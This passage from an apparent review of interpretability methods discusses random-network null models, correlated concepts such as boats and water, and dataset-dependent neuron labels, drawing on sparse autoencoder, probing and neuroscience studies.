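The largest comparison of this kind concerns sparse autoencoder latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of four altered versions of these models. A token is a word or word fragment, and its embedding is the vector that represents it at the model's input.

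| Version | What is random | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Re-randomised | All weights, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Each token has its own fixed vector |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | All weights apart from the token vectors | The trained token vectors |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training | Each token has its own fixed vector |
| Noise control | The token vectors, drawn afresh each time a token occurs | The trained weights, but no link between a token and its vector |

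For each autoencoder, the researchers picked 100 latents at random and had a language model describe each one. They then gave the model passages with some tokens marked and had it predict, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens activate the latent.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control had an AUC close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The results were similar when the researchers trained autoencoders on ten times as much text, and when they varied the number of latents in one of the smaller models. The trained and randomised models also tended to be closer to each other than either was to the noise control on measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations.

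The overlap did not hold for the smallest models, whose randomised versions scored relatively low. This fits an earlier result that Heap and colleagues cite. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023) found that automated scores did separate trained from random networks in transformers with a single layer. So these scores can respond to training, but a high average for a large model doesn't show that its latents reflect anything the model learned.

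Heap and colleagues expected the latents themselves to differ even where the scores agreed, and measured how widely each latent's activations spread over the vocabulary. Let pₜ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, across the examples that activate it most. The entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A latent that fires only on the token "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later latents respond to meaning or context. In the randomised models, entropy was lower and didn't rise in this way, because latents there tend to respond to one or a few tokens.

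Entropy reveals a difference that the interpretability scores don't, but it can't replace them. The noise control also had high entropy in every layer, because its latents fire on tokens that have nothing in common. A latent appears to represent an abstract concept only if it has both a good score and high entropy, and Heap and colleagues regard even that as preliminary evidence.

### Why random weights preserve concepts

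Heap and colleagues offer a simple model of how a random network could yield interpretable latents. Suppose that a few active features z, out of a large stock, produce the input x:

x = Dz + noise.

If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + new noise.

The features in z are unchanged and each is still active on the same inputs, but their directions are now the columns of WD instead of D. An autoencoder doesn't need to be given the directions in advance, so it may be able to find the features in Wx as it would in x. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in small simulations, random networks with such steps seemed to preserve this structure and sometimes to sharpen it. The researchers leave open whether preserving or sharpening matters more in language models.

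This explanation suits language because tokens already line up with many concepts, and each concept is rare. In chess, by contrast, a fork (one piece attacking two others) depends on the whole position, and no single move in the record of a game stands for it. Heap and colleagues cite a study of board-game models in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Random networks may therefore be much harder to outscore on the label "the word dog" than on "deception", which depends on how the parts of a text relate.

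Some scores also separate trained from random systems better than others. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses labelled photographs to compare trained autoencoders with two null models, an untrained autoencoder and random activations. Scores that match latents to the labelled concepts were much lower for both null models. But CKNNA, a score that compares which inputs count as neighbours, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. The failure that Heap and colleagues found therefore depends on the score and setting, and researchers have to run the null model to find out whether theirs is affected.

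### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder. The encoder weights determine when each latent fires, and the decoder weights give it a direction in activation space. Korznikov and colleagues tested three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction is random and never changes.
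- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts out random and can move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each latent responds are random, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder.

To test interpretability, a language model was used to describe 200 latents and then predict which of 100 passages would activate each one. Its accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.87 for the soft-frozen one, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The table shows three other measures for one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters.

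| Version | Variance explained | Classifying by the best single latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the random baselines match fully trained autoencoders. The figures they highlight come from whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline matched the fully trained autoencoder on all of them. Across models and layers, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

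The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of a true feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is practically zero, but a latent can move a long way towards a feature without reaching it.

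More importantly for labels, both decoder baselines keep a trained encoder, and an interpretability score depends on when a latent fires, which training shaped in the usual way. The frozen encoder is the better test because its firing pattern comes from random weights. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, which is far from matching a trained encoder. Still, a researcher who showed only the best latents could present a convincing set from random weights, with descriptions such as words for kindness.

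The causal-editing result shows that null models are useful for interventions too. Researchers replace some of the latents' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then check whether the language model places Paris in Japan instead of France while still saying that people in Paris speak French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and preserving the others. The soft-frozen version did as well as the fully trained one. However, the researchers train a mask to choose which latents to replace, so success shows that some combination of latents carries the fact about the country, but doesn't require any single latent to represent it.

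Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on synthetic data whose features they knew. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained each autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%.

These figures look worse than they are, because some planted features were thousands of times as common as others, and the autoencoders found the common ones. Given the frequencies the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An autoencoder that misses the rest can still describe most of what happens in the data. But "deception" may well be one of the rare features, and a good reconstruction does not show that any latent corresponds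 to it. Frequency is also only part of the problem. In a second dataset, where all features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered nearly all of them and the other three recovered almost none.

### The dead salmon

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes a well-known null model in neuroscience. Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They then compared the scanner's signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels (small volumes). The difference was significant at the 0.001 level in 16 voxels, some of which formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. With that many tests, chance alone would produce about eight false positives.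 After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the voxels was significant.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, after randomising all its weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and reduced each layer's activations to their main directions of variation. Several of these directions correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. As with the salmon, a correction would remove these weak correlations.

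Other cases survive any correction, because the match is real and large. To detect them, the paper proposes a test that uses random networks as the standard of comparison:

1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record its score, T.
2. Randomise the network B times, apply the same method each time, and record the scores.
3. Count the random networks, k, that score at least as high as T. The p-value is (1 + k) / (B + 1).

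If three of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4 / 101, or about 0.04. The test is valid for any number of random networks, B, but the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 networks.

The paper applies the test to linear probes that read a whole layer. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing in every layer of trained BERT, but they did not differ significantly from probes on 100 random versions in any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. A third set of probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. With the trained token embeddings alone, these probes explained about 45% of the variation. Adding random layers on top of the embeddings reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly, and the last trained layers clearly beat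 the random ones.

The sentiment result is consistent with BERT having information about sentiment. Words like "awful" and "wonderful" reveal much of a review's sentiment, and a random network preserves enough information about which words occurred for a probe to use them. Measuring what BERT has learned therefore requires comparing the trained network with a random one rather than with guessing.

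A researcher can also randomise the task instead of the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave each word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict these labels. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can succeed only by memorising them. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In one language model, probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but substantially more selective on the second. Control tasks matter most for fitted units such as concept vectors. A neuron's activations are fixed before anyone chooses a label, so they can't be fitted to it, although a search over many neurons can still find a chance match.

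### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. The table applies them to the "dog" neuron.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another sample of photographs would have given the neuron a different label |
| Misspecification | The neuron responds to vertical rails, and no label on the list comes close |
| Non-identifiability | "Dog" and "lead" fit equally well, because every dog in the photographs wears a lead |
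| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A researcher reports a high IoU as evidence that the classifier relies on the neuron |

Standard statistics can handle estimation error, and a low score for even the best label reveals misspecification. Comparisons with random networks expose many cases of the last failure, such as claims that a network computes a concept when its input already contains it. They help much less with non-identifiability, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes as the deepest of the four. A neuron in a trained network might score higher than every random network on both "dog" and "lead", and the comparison would give no reason to prefer either label.

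### Neurons that match unrelated experiments

Neuroscientists can't randomise a living brain, but they can analyse recordings that have nothing to do with the concept. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, did this for "action-value" neurons. In the experiments they examined, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, each rewarded with some probability. An action's value is the reward the animal expects from it, which researchers estimate from the animal's past choices and rewards. Many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent these values. Researchers usually label a neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing correlates significantly with the value of exactly one of the two actions, which should happen by chance for just under 10% of neurons.

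Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this test to simulated neurons, and to real ones that they paired with action values from unrelated, simulated sessions.

| Neurons | Share labelled "action-value" |
|---|---|
| Simulated, following an action value | 42% |
| Simulated, drifting at random | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey in another experiment | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
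| Basal ganglia of rats, paired with unrelated values | 43% |

In these simulations, the test identified randomly drifting neurons as action-value neurons as often as it identified real ones. This happens because an action's value changes over many trials as the animal learns, and a neuron's firing rate may drift over a similar period. Two slowly changing quantities will often rise or fall together by chance, but the standard test treats each trial as independent evidence. Collecting more trials doesn't necessarily help, because weaker correlations then count as significant.

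To fix this, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared each neuron's correlation with action values from its own session to its correlation with action values from other sessions. The values from other sessions change just as slowly but are unrelated to the neuron. In one set of recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%.

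The same problem could affect neurons in language models. The topic of a document changes slowly from word to word, and a neuron's activation may do the same, so neighbouring words, like neighbouring pixels, are not independent evidence. Shuffling the labels word by word would hide the problem because it destroys these slow changes, whereas pairing each document's activations with another document's labels would preserve them.

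A null model can also be too strict. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed their own recordings with several corrected tests. Even when they used the comparison with other sessions, they found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in several brain areas, including parts of the striatum. They also argued that this comparison can miss real action-value neurons. In their experiments, the better option switched sides at similar intervals in every session, so values from one session often correlated with those from another. A neuron that followed its own session's values would then also match values from other sessions, and might fail the test.

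Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein raised a second objection that pairing sessions does not address. The activity of neurons that track the probability of choosing an action also correlates with that action's value, and the usual test labelled 38% of such simulated neurons "action-value". Shin and colleagues found activity related to both quantities, often in the same neuron, which makes a single label doubtful even where the signal is real.

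### What a match in a random network means

Researchers have drawn almost opposite conclusions from similar results. Baek and colleagues treat the face units in untrained networks as a discovery. If random connections can produce face units, they may help explain how animals could have face cells before seeing many faces. Heap and colleagues see high scores in random language models mainly as a weakness of the scores, though they allow that the autoencoders might be correctly describing something simple that random networks do, such as preserving the structure of their input.

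The two readings are compatible. Suppose that a latent in a random language model fires on every "dog" token and on no others. The label "dog" is accurate and will predict the latent's activations on new text, even though the model did not learn to detect dogs.

Random networks therefore pose little problem for the similarity view, according to which a unit encodes whichever concept best predicts its activations. By that standard, the latent encodes "dog" whether or not anyone trained the network. But the view's defenders must accept that encoding is common and easy to achieve, and that we learn little from it about what a network can do. A random network can just as easily meet Harding's first criterion, that the activations carry information about the concept.

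The results are a bigger problem for anyone who uses scores as evidence of function. Freiesleben requires a unit to play the concept's role in the network's predictions, and Harding requires the system to use the information for its task. A random language model predicts text very badly whatever its latents do, so they have hardly any successful performance to contribute to. They also have no function on Millikan's account, because they haven't been selected for anything. If latents in trained and random models have the same scores, those scores can't show that the trained model's latents have a function.

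Units whose selectivity arises from random weights can still have a function, though. Baek and colleagues found that face-selective units allow an otherwise untrained network to detect faces. If someone trains a classifier on the responses of such units and keeps the connections that reduce its errors, the classifier becomes their consumer in Millikan's sense. The units could then represent faces even though training never changed them.

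For the same reason, it would be a mistake to judge a neuron's label only by how far its score exceeds the score in a random network. The difference is a reasonable measure of what training added to the match, but a trained language model may depend heavily on a latent for the word "dog" that a random model would also have. Subtracting the random model's score would make that latent look worthless.

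## Experiments with concepts that occur together

Every score s(a, c) depends only on a unit's activations a and a concept's labels c. Two concepts that always occur together in the probing dataset, like the hearts and kidneys in Quine's example, therefore get the same score under every formula. More images reduce the margin of error around both scores, but the scores stay equal as long as the concepts keep occurring together.

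Pixel-level labels can sometimes separate concepts that occur together. A boat and the water under it occupy different parts of a photograph, so an IoU calculated pixel by pixel can separate them even if every photograph shows both. This doesn't work for concepts that share pixels, such as "fire engine" and "red". It is also unreliable in late layers, where a unit's activation at one position depends on a large surrounding area, so a unit that fires only when water is present may still fire at the position of the boat.

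### Boats and water

Nearly identical labels cause much the same problem as identical ones. Suppose that 900 of 10,000 photographs show water and 500 show boats, and that every boat is on water. A unit fires on 90% of the photographs with water, whether or not they show a boat, and on no others.

| | Boat | No boat |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Fires on 450 of 500 | Fires on 360 of 400 |
| No water | No photographs | Fires on 0 of 9,100 |

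"Water" has an IoU of 810 / 900 = 0.90, and "boat" has an IoU of 450 / (450 + 360 + 50) = 0.52. A researcher with both labels on the list will correctly choose "water". If "water" is not on the list, the researcher will probably choose "boat", and nothing about its score will look suspicious. The correlation between "boat" and the unit's firing is 0.69, about 69 standard errors from zero, so it would remain significant after any correction for the number of labels tried.

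The wrong label gets its score from the right one:

corr(unit, boat) = corr(unit, water) × corr(water, boat) = 0.94 × 0.73 = 0.69.

This equation holds because boats make no difference to the unit's activation once we know whether water is present. The more consistently the two concepts occur together, the less the wrong label's score falls below the correct label's.

If boats appear in 850 of the 900 photographs with water, the IoU for "boat" rises to 765 / 895 = 0.85, and its correlation with firing rises to 0.91. "Water" still scores higher on both measures, but by less than the margin of error on either score, which is about 0.08 with 1,000 candidate labels. The decisive evidence is that the unit fires on 45 of the 50 photographs that show water without a boat, which is very hard to explain if it detects boats. A score for the whole dataset gives those 50 photographs little weight because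 they are such a small share of it.

Even this comparison can't distinguish "water" from "water or boat". There are no photographs of boats out of the water, so the two concepts have identical labels and tie exactly. A few photographs of boats on trailers would separate them.

### Labels missing from the list

Yan and colleagues' theorem about bootstrap explanations assumes that the list of candidates includes the right concept, so if "water" isn't on the list, "boat" can be correct by definition. Even very long lists can lack a better label. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 channels of the image classifier ResNet-50, starting with the class names of ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. They then added labels that a vision-language model had proposed after seeing each channel's most activating images. Their method switched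 to an added label for 71 channels. To check the labels, they generated pictures of each one and measured how strongly the pictures activated the channel. The average rose from 34% to 39% of the channel's maximum activation. An added label can also be wrong, but the result suggests that the original list had no adequate name for many of the channels.

### Classifiers trained without the concept

In real photographs, a concept has many companions, and researchers rarely know which ones matter. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a classifier can do with the companions alone. They worked with concept vectors in a late layer of ResNet-50, and took 148 object concepts, such as building, dog and car, from Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection. For each concept, they followed this procedure:

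1. Train a linear classifier on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it.
2. Run the classifier on more images without the concept, and collect 50 that it wrongly accepts.
3. Train a second classifier to separate these 50 false positives from ordinary images without the concept.
4. Test both classifiers on 100 new images with the concept and 100 without it.

The second classifier is trained without any labelled examples of the concept. For "horse", it might learn from pictures of empty pastures. Yet its accuracy averaged 74%, compared with 81% for the first classifier and 50% for guessing. The two concept vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

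The accuracy is better evidence than the cosine similarity. The similarity is partly a result of the procedure, because the first classifier was used to select the second one's training examples. Some of the 74% may also come from the concept itself. Cows have legs and fur, as horses do, so a classifier that detects these features has learned something about horses. If annotators overlooked a small car in the background of a street, the training examples for the second "car" classifier may even have included cars.

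Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also generated images that activate each concept vector as strongly as possible. The images for "boat" contained water, those for "car" contained road, and those for "horse" contained grass or hay. The images contained less of this background when the researchers trained the vector on the object's outline instead of a label for the whole image. Many vectors for "building" relied on the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

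They proposed three measures to replace ordinary accuracy:

- *Hard accuracy* is the classifier's accuracy after the researchers replace the background of each test image with a random image that doesn't contain the concept.
- The *segmentation score* is the share of the evidence for the concept that comes from inside its outline.
- *Augmentation robustness* measures how little the unit's value changes when the researchers flip an image, remove its colour, add noise or replace its background. If an edit changes the activations by Δz, and v is the concept vector with length 1, the score is 1 − |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖, averaged over images.

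| How they obtained the concept vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on image labels | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| The same, ignoring position in the image | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Training on outlines | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| The same, ignoring position in the image | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

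The ordinary classifier's accuracy falls from 0.83 to 0.55, only slightly better than guessing. The methods with the highest ordinary accuracy also have the lowest hard accuracy. Even the vectors trained on outlines reach only 0.61, which suggests that pasted backgrounds disrupt the network in other ways too. ResNet-50's own accuracy on the edited images would help show how much of the drop comes from this disruption.

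The robustness scores are less informative than they look, because a random direction that represents nothing would score above 0.99. This layer has about 100,000 dimensions, and a random direction in such a large space is almost perpendicular to any given change.

These vectors do carry some information about their concepts. Moving activations along the "dog" vector raised the probability of a dog breed about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes. A typical vector therefore seems to mix its concept with others that occur alongside it, and the vector's accuracy doesn't measure how much of each it contains.

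### What carries over to single neurons

A concept vector is more susceptible to this problem than a neuron because labels can shift the vector towards roads or grass, but they can't shift a neuron. With 100 training images and 100,000 dimensions, many directions separate the two groups perfectly, and training selects one of them.

But researchers do use labels to select neurons. Someone who searches a layer for its best "boat" neuron will find the water unit from the example if no other unit has an IoU above 0.52. Training can also make a neuron respond both to a concept and to things that often appear with it. For example, Dreyer and colleagues found that an ImageNet classifier relies on snow to recognise shovels.

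Researchers can apply the second step of the procedure to neurons without training a classifier, by collecting the images on which a unit fires although the concept is absent and looking for what they have in common. For the label "boat", the water unit has 360 such images. All of them show water, which a researcher can see even if nobody has labelled it beforehand.

### How false credit grows with correlation

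To measure how much credit a concept wrongly receives for occurring alongside another, researchers need data in which they know what affects the activations. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) simulated small images of coloured shapes along with 100 concepts. Of these, 15 affected the images. Another 60 did not, but each had a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with one of the 15, and 22 were independent of everything. The researchers trained 90 networks to predict an outcome from the images, and gave each scoring method 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

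The 60 correlated concepts have no effect on the network's input, so its activations can't depend on them, and any credit they receive is false. Linear probes gave 8 to 12 times as much credit to concepts with a correlation of 0.6 as to independent ones. The ratio is large partly because independent concepts receive so little credit, but the increase roughly matches the boat equation. In that equation, the share of variance that a correlated concept appears to explain is proportional to the square of its correlation with the real cause, so it is nine times as high at 0.6 as at 0.2.

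The alternative that Rane and colleagues propose, ICON, scores all the concepts together:

1. Find the weighted sum of a layer's neurons and the weighted sum of the concepts that vary together most strongly. The outcome counts as one of the concepts.
2. Subtract what this pair accounts for and search for the next pair, until new pairs add very little.
3. Within each pair, rank the concepts by the size of their weights. Give the first concept credit for all the variance it explains, and each later one credit only for what it adds.
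4. Add up each concept's credit over all the pairs, and report the remaining variance as unexplained.

The boat example illustrates the third step. Water alone explains 0.94² = 0.89 of the variance in the unit's firing, and boats alone explain 0.69² = 0.47. If water is credited first, it is assigned 0.89 and boats are assigned nothing. If boats are credited first, they are assigned 0.47 and water is assigned the remaining 0.42. Averaging the two orders would assign 0.65 to water and 0.24 to boats. ICON credits the concept with the larger weight first, which is the right order for this unit. In the simulations, ICON's false credit at a correlation of 0.6 was at most 1.2 times its false credit for independent concepts.

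However, the ranking is a convention. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to assign shared variance, and they chose this rule because it reduces false positives. For a unit that responds strongly to boats and weakly to water, the rule would tend to underestimate the effect of water. If the two concepts have identical labels, there is no basis in the data for ranking either one first.

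ICON also can't identify a concept that isn't on the list. If "water" were missing, boats would get 0.47 and 0.53 would remain unexplained. The unexplained share is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that the missing concept is water, and it also includes anything the layer encodes nonlinearly. In the skin-cancer classifiers that Rane and colleagues studied, the unexplained share was about 0.8 or more in every hidden layer, so a high value isn't unusual.

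Rane and colleagues used one of these classifiers to test what happens when only the data change. Its training images did not include the dark ring that a microscope lens can leave around an image. They added this ring to different shares of the melanoma images in nine test datasets, so that its correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's score for the ring rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total, while ICON's score for it stayed below 1% in the last two layers. Rane and colleagues treat zero as the right answer in this test, because the network could not have learned to rely on the ring. That is reasonable, although a network can respond to a pattern that was absent from its training data, and ICON itself found the ring in the early layers.

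They also tested a single unit, the output of a network that estimates people's age from brain scans. Of the concepts they tested, employment status had the second-highest probe score for this output, after age itself. Retired people tend to be older, so this score is little evidence that the network detects anything related to work. When the researchers controlled for age and the other leading concepts, they found no significant link between the output and employment status.

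### Why some probes cope with correlation

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a more reassuring result in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and ran them through two language models. They then trained probes and sparse autoencoders on the models' activations, while making science sentences increasingly likely to be positive. For each concept, they recorded its highest correlation with any of the resulting units. The probes' scores held steady until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached about 0.5, then worsened.

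Mueller and colleagues correlated the concepts in the sentences they used to train the probes, whereas Rane and colleagues correlated them in the data they used to compute the scores. At moderate correlations, Mueller and colleagues' training data still contained many negative science sentences and many positive sentences about other subjects, so a probe could learn to tell science from positive sentiment.

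The probes also had different tasks. Sentiment is present in the sentences, so the experiment tested whether a probe would detect it or the concept that occurs with it. In the simulated images, the correlated concepts had no effect on the picture, so a probe could succeed only by using something else. Sample size may matter as well. Mueller and colleagues had more than 380,000 training sentences and four concepts to distinguish, whereas Rane and colleagues used 500 images and 30 concepts.

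The results are therefore compatible. An ordinary neuron label is closer to the simulations, because nobody retrains the neuron and its score comes from a dataset in which boats and water already occur together. A correlation of 0.5 between concepts is not a safe limit here, because if a neuron tracks water perfectly, a concept that correlates with water at 0.5 will score 0.5.

One type of autoencoder in the same study, trained on differences between pairs of sentences, kept its scores even at the highest setting, which Mueller and colleagues describe as complete correlation. But according to their description of the data, sentences about other subjects could still be positive, negative or neutral, so the labels for "science" and "positive" would have differed on many sentences. The result would therefore not contradict the argument about identical labels. Mueller and colleagues accept that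 no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions.

They also found that latents with good scores did not control concepts independently. When they set the latent that best matched one concept to five times its maximum activation, other concepts usually changed too. On average, the effect on the intended concept was smaller than the combined effect on the others. Such an extreme setting may exaggerate the side effects, but the scores did not indicate that there would be any.

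### Varying a concept and its companion separately

To test whether a neuron responds to boats or to water, a researcher needs photographs of each without the other. The easiest place to look is the existing dataset. The researcher can compare photographs of water with and without boats, then compare photographs without boats that do and don't show water. This requires labels for both concepts and enough photographs in each group, but sometimes a group is empty. For example, Rane and colleagues wanted to test the age network on people whose employment status was unrelated to their age, but some age groups contained no retired people.

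Researchers can also edit the inputs, for example by covering the concept and leaving the things that usually appear with it visible. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes such a test on networks trained to output one number for each labelled concept. Some outputs still indicated a concept after the researchers had covered it completely, so those outputs must have depended on the rest of the image. The test requires knowing where the concept is, and the edited image may look so unusual that the network responds to the editing.

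If several descriptions fit a neuron's most activating images, researchers can test each one separately. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, did this for a neuron whose top images suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The first description had an activation rate of 0.98, and the second only 0.26. Such a test can rule out a co-occurring concept that someone has proposed as a label, but it won't produce the right label if nobody has thought of it.

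Contrastive labelling looks for companions automatically. Bouanani and colleagues apply it to single channels and to sparse autoencoder latents:

1. Take the images that activate the unit most.
2. For each one, find the most similar image that activates the unit less than average. A separate model, CLIP, which matches images to text, measures the similarity.
3. Show both sets to a vision-language model, and ask what the first set has in common that the second lacks. Add its answers to the list of candidate labels.
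4. Represent each image as a vector of length 1 in CLIP's space, p for an activating image and q for its partner. Subtract what they share, v = p − γ(p · q)q, where γ sets the strength of the subtraction.
5. Average these vectors, giving more weight to stronger activations, and choose the label whose text vector matches best.

For one latent, nearly all the top images showed a spider on its web, and other methods labelled the latent "spider" or "garden spider". The partner images showed spiders and insects without webs. After the subtraction, the method chose "spider web", and generated pictures of webs activated the latent strongly. Also, one of the latent's top images showed a web with no spider.

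Across four networks and autoencoders, pictures generated from the contrastive labels activated the units 14% more strongly than pictures generated from the same method's labels without the subtraction. This test has a weakness, because an image generator asked for a spider web may also add a spider. When Bouanani and colleagues measured the correlation between labels and activations on real photographs, a different method scored highest.

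The method requires images that contain the companion but lack the concept, and a specialised dataset may have none. The partner images may also contain the concept itself. For example, the water unit fails to fire on 50 photographs of boats on water. One of these could easily be the closest match for a photograph that does activate the unit, and the subtraction would then remove water as well as boats.

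Something similar happened to a latent that other methods labelled "elephant". Its partner images showed other animals in the same habitat, so the subtraction removed most of what elephants share with other animals, and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. Halving γ gave "African elephant". On skin images, where CLIP's embeddings of the two sets were almost identical, full subtraction also did worse than no subtraction with the original list of labels. Bouanani and colleagues leave open how to choose γ for a given unit.

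## Scoring the same neuron on different data

A researcher has to think of water before testing whether a neuron responds to boats or to water. Scoring the neuron again on data from another source takes less foresight, because concepts appear alongside different things in a new dataset. If some of the new boats are on trailers, a neuron that responds to water won't respond to them, and its score for "boat" will fall even if nobody suspected water.

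A neuron's activation for a given input doesn't depend on the dataset used to score it. If a label fits on one dataset but not on another, it described the neuron's behavior only on the first. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can disagree completely on unseen data. Bootstrap resampling can't reveal that a label is limited in this way, because it draws only from the original dataset.

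A different best label on the new data doesn't prove that the old one was wrong. Every dataset has some inputs that activate a neuron more than the rest, so if a bus neuron processes photographs without buses, its top ten will show something else, perhaps vans. Network Dissection also sets a new threshold for each dataset, so the neuron will count as active at 0.5% of positions there too. A comparison should therefore include the size of the activations as well as the labels.

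### A BERT neuron with three labels

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through the language model BERT. The sources were questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and a set of online novels. The researchers recorded how strongly each sentence activated 768 neurons in the last layer, then looked at the ten sentences that activated a neuron most.

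Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, it responded most to sentences about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only the Quora data could easily have labelled it a song neuron.

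To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which source each set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

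In a small sample, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe the sample as 25 neurons, but the counts for the separate sources add up to 25, so these seem to be 25 sets from fewer neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, but they checked only whether ten sentences looked alike. Bau and colleagues used a much stricter test, whether a direction matched a concept over a whole dataset, and found that rotating a layer of AlexNet removed most of the matches.

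Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets. A linear classifier could tell from the activations which source a sentence came from, so each source occupies its own region of activation space, and a neuron's top sentences come from a different region for each source. Sentences close together in this space also tend to have similar meanings. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they may share a topic unrelated to what the direction represents. The researchers found that top sentences resembled close neighbours more when annotators had seen a pattern in them. This supports the explanation but doesn't show how much of the illusion it accounts for. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, reporting from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

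The ranges of a neuron's top ten activations from two sources overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten sentences from one source activated the neuron more than any from the other, so the weaker set may reveal little about what the neuron responds to most strongly. Pooling the sources and calculating purity and coverage at a single threshold would test "questions about songs" better than comparing separate top tens.

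### Two sets of photographs

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection on a scene classifier separately with two collections of photographs in Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. On each collection, 123 neurons matched some concept with an IoU above 0.04. According to the main text, 60 of them had very different labels on the two collections, but the appendix gives the number as 69.

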